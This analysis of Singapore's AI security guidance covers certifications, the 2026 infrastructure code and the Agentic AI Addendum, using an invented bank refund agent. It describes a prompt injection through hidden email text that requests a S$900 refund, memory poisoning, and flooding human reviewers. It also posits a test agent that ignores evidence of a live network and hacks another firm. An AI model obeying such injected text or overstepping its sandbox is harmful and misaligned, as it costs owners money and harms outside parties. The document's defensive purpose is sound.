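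When CSA wrote in June 2026 that the two certifications include "mandatory cloud and AI security requirements", it probably meant that the AI requirements are mandatory for organisations that have included AI in their certificate. Applicants for Cyber Essentials choose at least one of four areas (classical cybersecurity, cloud, operational technology and AI), and the AI clauses apply only if they choose AI. CSA's *Certification for the Cyber Trust mark* also treats AI security as a separate area with its own subsidy, and *CSA SG Cyber Safe*, a guide for applicants from the certification body BSI, lists it as an add-on.

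The Cyber Trust mark will be compulsory for three groups, according to Baker McKenzie (2026): CII owners, the auditors who check them, and licensed firms that provide penetration testing or security monitoring. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *CSA to Raise Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Information Infrastructure Owners* (2026), CII owners must reach Level 5, the highest, by the end of 2027, and their auditors must do so by the end of 2026. The licensed firms need Level 3, also by the end of 2026.

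The Cybersecurity Act already regulates CII itself, so for CII owners the mark covers the other systems that support the business. A bank's chatbot would usually be one of these. The ministry notes that the mark now accounts for AI risks, but doesn't state that a CII owner's certificate must include AI security. It is unclear whether an owner may leave it out, though one that depends heavily on AI would find that hard to justify.

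### The 2026 code and the national strategy

CSA issued a new code of practice for CII on 29 July 2026, four weeks after Koh retired. Unlike the Guidelines, it has legal force, and most of its new duties apply from 29 July 2027. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's CSA issues updated Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure* (2026), boards must maintain a written framework for managing cyber risk and review it at least once a year. Directors must also take annual training and receive a briefing on threats every six months. Koh's letter in May had asked boards to take charge of cyber risk, and the code makes much of that a legal duty.

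The law firm mentions no duty specific to AI systems. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated* (2026) describes AI as something attackers use to find vulnerabilities faster. Computer Weekly's *Singapore to hold CII boards accountable as AI reshapes OT threat landscape* (2026) reports an example from Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity. An attacker with no experience of industrial control systems used commercial AI tools to try to break into a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attempt failed, but the tools helped the attacker identify a server connected to the control system and prepare an automated attack.

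The code may still affect AI systems that connect to CII. Suppose the invented bank's account system is CII and its chatbot looks up balances there. The chatbot would probably count as an "interconnected system", and the code now applies some mandatory controls to such systems. The bank would have to include the chatbot in an inventory, give the chatbot's accounts only the privileges they need, and require administrators to log in with more than a password. It would also have to separate the chatbot's network from others, disable unused services, apply patches promptly and monitor for suspicious activity. These measures limit what an attacker can reach through the chatbot, which is much of what CSA means by system-level security, but they wouldn't detect a poisoned dataset.

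The reported measures in the national cybersecurity strategy of 13 October 2026 include no new requirements for securing AI systems. Chee (2026), in *Singapore refreshes cyber strategy with new national tool to block malware*, lists the strategy's main aims as defending critical infrastructure, stopping attacks before they reach users, building AI and quantum capabilities, and working with other countries. The main new measure is a service, due in 2027, to block known phishing and malware sites. The title of CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026) suggests that the government also wants to use AI for defence.

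### Should the guidance be compulsory?

CSA says its guidance is voluntary because organisations use AI in many different ways and AI security is still a young field. Both reasons have some merit. A rule that suits a bank's chatbot might make no sense for a factory's camera system, and a list of required controls could be out of date before companies had finished implementing it. Some rules would also be impossible to follow, such as one requiring the bank to document the origin of training data that its supplier won't disclose.

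But a team under pressure to launch can skip any recommendation that slows it down, and if data leaks, customers bear much of the harm. CSA's broad wording also makes it hard to tell whether an organisation has followed the advice. Checking whether a company has a list of its AI tools is much easier than judging whether its security checks were "appropriate and effective".

CSA's decisions suggest that it sees the limits of voluntary schemes. It introduced the Cyber Trust mark in 2022 as a voluntary certification, then made it compulsory for the organisations whose failure would do the most damage. In 2025, CSA was also considering requiring companies that handle sensitive data to hold one of its cybersecurity marks before they could obtain licences or bid for government contracts.

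A reasonable middle course would be for CSA to require CII owners to carry out the four-step assessment for important AI systems, keep the records and have a senior person accept the remaining risk, but let them choose the controls. This would allow for varied uses and changing technology, and the new code already treats boards in much the same way. It wouldn't guarantee good assessments, but it would make them harder to skip entirely.

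There appears to be no public figure for how many organisations use the Guidelines, and no study of whether those that do have fewer or less serious incidents. CSA reports that more than 800 organisations had at least one Cyber Essentials certification by early 2026, but doesn't say how many included AI security. CSA does support trials of AI for cyber defence. It funds up to 70% of their cost and, according to Computer Weekly, will publish the findings even when they are inconclusive. Similar trials of the Guidelines could show which of the 14 recommendations are worth making compulsory.

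## Does the lifecycle approach work for AI agents?

The lifecycle approach works fairly well when an outsider tries to manipulate an agent, as long as the owner can see where the agent's data comes from. It works less well for rented agents and only partly covers agents that do harm without an attacker.

Testers got the imaginary bank's chatbot to promise a refund that the bank doesn't offer. The chatbot couldn't move money, so the bank only had to correct a false promise. If the bank connected the model to its payment system so that the model could issue refunds itself, the same trick would cost the bank money, perhaps many times before anyone noticed.

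The bank has turned its chatbot into an agent by giving it a tool, which is a program the model can call, and permission to use that tool on real accounts. Many agents also have a memory that stores notes between tasks, so a manipulation can continue to affect the agent after the conversation ends. If an attacker gets an agent to save a note in March that a supplier's invoices need no checking, the agent may act on it in June, when nobody remembers the original message.

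CSA has already issued an advisory on OpenClaw and other autonomous agents, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*. The risks include unpatched vulnerabilities, weak access controls and exposure of sensitive data. CSA recommends installing updates, using only trusted "skills" (add-ons that give the agent new abilities), requiring human approval, and applying least privilege (granting only the access a task needs). Updates and least privilege would be good advice for any program, but human approval is on the list because an agent can act before its user sees what it is about to do.

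### What the Addendum keeps and adds

Minister Josephine Teo announced the draft Addendum at Singapore International Cyber Week, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025). CSA published the final version on 17 June 2026, two weeks before Koh retired.

The Addendum keeps the lifecycle and the four-step risk assessment. In *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the final version, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises owners to read the Addendum alongside the Guidelines and the Companion Guide. The main change to the assessment is that owners map the agent's workflow, tracing how information gets from each input to each action, and look for places where an attacker could interfere.

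The lifecycle approach is harder to apply to more autonomous agents. The Addendum grades autonomy from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, a model answers a request and does nothing else. At levels 1 and 2, the designer fixes some or all of the steps. At level 3, the agent chooses its own tools and steps and can change its plan along the way. An engineer can map every path through a fixed workflow before launch, but a fully autonomous agent has too many possible paths to list, so its owner needs controls that work while it is running.

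CSA also lists risks by capability. An agent that searches the web may read a hostile page, for example, while one that sends emails may send confidential files to the wrong person. Owners can start from what their agent can do and ignore the risks that don't apply. This saves work, but some capabilities are much broader than others. An agent that can write and run code can do almost anything its computer allows, including things the owner never thought of as separate capabilities.

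The controls include limits on agency, which restrict the tools an agent has and how far it can use them. For instance, the bank could cap each refund at S$50 and enforce the cap in the payment system, where no message to the model can change it.

The Addendum also covers secure communication between agents. If one agent reads customers' emails and another issues refunds, the second must verify that a request came from the first. Authentication can confirm this, but it can't show that the request is sound, because an agent misled by an email will pass on the bad request under its own identity.

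CSA illustrates the advice with coding assistants, automated client onboarding and automated fraud detection, which operate at different levels of autonomy. All three are likely to handle material that outsiders can influence. A coding assistant may read a stranger's software library, an onboarding system reads documents from people the company doesn't yet know, and a fraud detector checks payments that criminals may have designed to look normal.

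### Taint tracing in a refund agent

Taint tracing means following untrusted data through a workflow and treating everything it reaches as untrusted. Programmers have long used it in conventional software, where a program can label whatever a user types and refuse to put the labelled text into a sensitive command.

Suppose a customer emails the bank to complain about a S$40 late fee. The email also contains white text on a white background saying that a manager has approved a refund of S$900 to a different account. An employee wouldn't see this text, but the agent reads it along with the rest of the email.

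| Step | What the agent handles | Is it tainted? |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The complaint and the hidden text | Yes, because an outsider wrote it |
| The agent summarises the email | A summary in the agent's own words | Yes, because the summary depends on the email |
| The agent looks up the account | The bank's record of the S$40 fee | No, although the email influenced which record the agent opened |
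| The agent drafts a refund request | An amount, a destination and a reason | Yes, because the model had read the email when it wrote the request |
| The agent calls the refund tool | The finished request | Yes, so the bank must check it before any money moves |

A less careful design would fail at the summary, which looks like an internal document. A second agent that received only the summary might treat it as the bank's own view. Taint tracing keeps the label attached to the summary, and the label must also stay with any note about the case that the agent saves in its memory.

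At the last step, the bank could block the request, send it to a member of staff or check it with ordinary software. The software check would probably work best for small refunds. A program outside the model would confirm that the bank charged the fee, then return that amount to the account that paid it. The email could still prompt a refund, but it couldn't affect the amount or the destination. In this case, the program would find a S$40 fee, reject the request for S$900 and alert someone.

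Asking a second language model whether the email looks safe would be a weaker check, because the hidden text might mislead that model too.

The main difficulty is that taint spreads quickly, since a single email can influence everything a language model writes afterwards in the same task. Almost everything an agent writes will be tainted if it answers customers all day. If every tainted request needs a person's approval, the bank's staff will be processing refunds again, and the agent will save them little more than the typing.

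The bank therefore has to decide which tainted requests are dangerous enough to stop. It might automatically refund fees of up to S$50 to the account that paid them, and send everything else to staff. An attacker could then submit many small claims, so the bank would also need a monthly limit on each customer's total refunds.

This work fits the lifecycle well. The bank maps the workflow during planning, builds the labels during development, and tests the agent with hostile emails before deployment. During operations, a team may propose a new tool, such as one that changes a customer's address. Adding it would look minor to that team, but it would create a new path from an outsider's email to a sensitive action, so the bank would need to revise its map.

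Taint tracing can't find every problem. If an attacker has poisoned the model, the agent may misbehave while handling only trusted data. Even without an attack, the agent may mishandle a genuine email.

### Rented agents and shared responsibility

CSA admits in the Addendum that organisations buying hosted services often can't see or control enough to trace data. If the bank rents its agent, emails go into the provider's system and refund requests come out, but the bank doesn't know whether the agent wrote a particular request after reading a customer's email, a web page or a note in its memory.

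The bank controls the refund tool, so it can still treat every request from the provider as tainted and check it there. This is cruder than full tracing because the bank can't use a request's history to judge whether it is risky, and staff would probably have to review more requests. But it protects the money, and a buyer can do it without the provider's help.

The Addendum also does not settle how providers and users should divide responsibility. In ordinary cloud computing, the provider typically secures the data centre and the customer manages its own accounts and settings. Responsibility for an agent's behaviour is harder to divide, because the provider trained the model while the bank wrote its instructions and connected it to the payment system. If the provider updates the model and the agent starts approving bad claims, each side can reasonably say the other contributed to the failure.

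Until there is a settled rule, customers have to rely heavily on their contracts with providers. The bank would want notice before the model changes, access to logs of what the agent read and did, and the right to disconnect the agent immediately. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small shop that subscribes to the same service probably has to accept whatever the provider offers.

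The Addendum's control tables also appear to cover only the first four stages of the lifecycle, from planning to operations, and to omit end of life. The Companion Guide still applies as a baseline, so owners have some advice on disposal. But besides disposing of the model and its data, the bank would need to cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, delete its memory, stop its scheduled tasks and set other agents to reject requests in its name. A forgotten account is more dangerous if it can issue refunds than if it can only read balances.

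### The American Chamber's objections

The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, wrote to Koh about the draft on 30 December 2025, the day before the consultation closed. In its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation Feedback* (2025), the Chamber broadly supported the draft. It praised the practical examples and workflow maps, and welcomed CSA's confirmation that the Addendum wasn't mandatory. Its most important requests concerned taint tracing and human oversight.

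The Chamber asked how companies could identify tainted data without building "entirely new, resource-intensive systems", how to follow the data throughout a system's life, and how much weight to give these controls compared with other security measures. It also asked for help defining trust and criticality, since these vary with a company's industry and size.

Tracing is easiest when a team builds it in from the start, but many companies will be adding agents to software that has no way to carry a label from one program to the next. These companies could start with their agents' most dangerous actions and work out what outside data can reach each one. The bank, for example, would trace the inputs to its refund tool before those to the tool that looks up branch opening hours.

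AmChamSG suggested relying on existing practices, such as supply-chain policies and data classification. These would help, but most classification schemes record how confidential a document is, while taint depends on who could have written or altered it. A customer's medical letter may be highly confidential and completely untrusted. The bank could add a taint label to its existing scheme, but it couldn't work out that label from the confidentiality label.

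On human oversight, the Chamber cited "Overwhelming Human In the Loop", a threat in which reviewers face more decisions than they can properly consider. The Addendum takes this threat from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks. To address this threat, CSA's draft called for "adequate" oversight. The Chamber asked what would count as adequate, especially for irreversible decisions, and how people could oversee agents that make decisions so quickly.

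The objection about speed is strong. A person who has to approve 400 refunds a day will soon approve them out of habit, and an attacker can make this worse by sending hundreds of harmless claims before the fraudulent one. Hiring more reviewers helps only up to a point, because an agent can always produce requests faster than they can check them.

It would be better for software to enforce the routine limits at the agent's speed, and for people to make only the few decisions that are large, unusual or irreversible. The bank can also make some decisions reversible by holding each refund for a day before paying it. To measure whether human review is adequate, managers could mix some bad requests in with the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve nearly all of them, the approval step provides little security, even if the bank has documented it carefully.

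The Chamber proposed regular penetration tests, especially after a change to the application. These tests would show whether the limits still hold when the bank installs a new version, but they wouldn't help a reviewer judge the request on the screen.

Its remaining suggestions were more administrative. It asked CSA either to align the personal data requirements with existing cybersecurity certifications, instead of creating new ones for agents, or to explain how the risks arise specifically in agents. It also asked for a reference to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations.

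In the summary of the final version, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore thanks its industry, government and international partners but doesn't say which comments it accepted or why it rejected others. A short published reply to each main objection would have been useful, particularly on oversight, where companies have to make staffing decisions based on a single adjective.

Some of the practical detail may come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's telecommunications and media regulator, which has published a separate governance framework for agents. Computer Weekly reports that IMDA calls the framework a "living document", has asked companies for case studies, and is developing guidelines for testing agentic applications. Good test methods would help with the Chamber's questions because companies could compare their results with a common standard.

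### Agents that do harm without an attacker

CSA's approach is harder to apply when an agent does damage that no attacker wanted. Suppose a software company tests whether its agent can break into a simulated network. The testers tell the agent that everything it can reach is part of the simulation, but a configuration mistake has connected the agent to the internet. The agent sees signs that its surroundings are real, discounts them and breaks into another company's system.

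CSA's approach deals well with the configuration mistake. Environment segmentation, a standard control that separates a system's network from others, would keep the agent away from outside computers if it worked. An owner following the lifecycle would check the separation before deployment and after each change. A cautious owner would add a second barrier, such as an independent system that cuts the connection when it detects traffic to an unknown address.

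Least privilege helps less here than it would at the bank. The bank can refuse to give its agent hacking tools, but testers who want to know whether a model can break into a network have to let it try. Nearly all the protection therefore depends on containment.

The configuration is part of the problem, but the agent's behaviour is also misaligned, or contrary to what the developer intended, because it pursues its task recklessly despite the evidence available to it. No outsider has tricked it into attacking anyone.

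Taint tracing would probably make little difference, because it treats the owner's instructions as reliable and outside data as possibly hostile. In this case, the testers' statement that everything is simulated is false, and the outside evidence is correct. A model that always put its instructions ahead of what it found would make the same mistake.

CSA writes that the Addendum doesn't specifically address AI safety, yet the document lists "misaligned and deceptive behaviours" among the threats. The inconsistency is understandable. Security usually concerns harm caused by an adversary, while safety also covers harm without one. An agency can keep the two subjects fairly separate when a system only produces text. But when an agent can upload software or move money, its victims suffer the same damage whether an attacker misled the agent or it acted recklessly on its own.

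Many of the controls also work regardless of why an agent misbehaves. A blocked connection stops a reckless agent as well as a manipulated one, and a S$50 limit applies to every refund. Excluding safety therefore matters less for containment than it first appears.

When testing an agent, a security team naturally asks what a hostile person could make it do, and so uses hostile inputs. The team might never test how the agent behaves when an honest employee gives it a difficult task and a mistaken description of its environment. An owner could add that case before deployment, for example by telling the agent that an environment is simulated, planting clear evidence that it is real, and checking whether the agent stops to ask.

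The risk assessment would also need a wider scope. CSA asks owners to protect their own AI systems, but the agent broke into a system belonging to another company, which had no say in how the testers set up the exercise. An owner that considered only its own losses could underestimate the danger of an agent whose mistakes mostly harm others.
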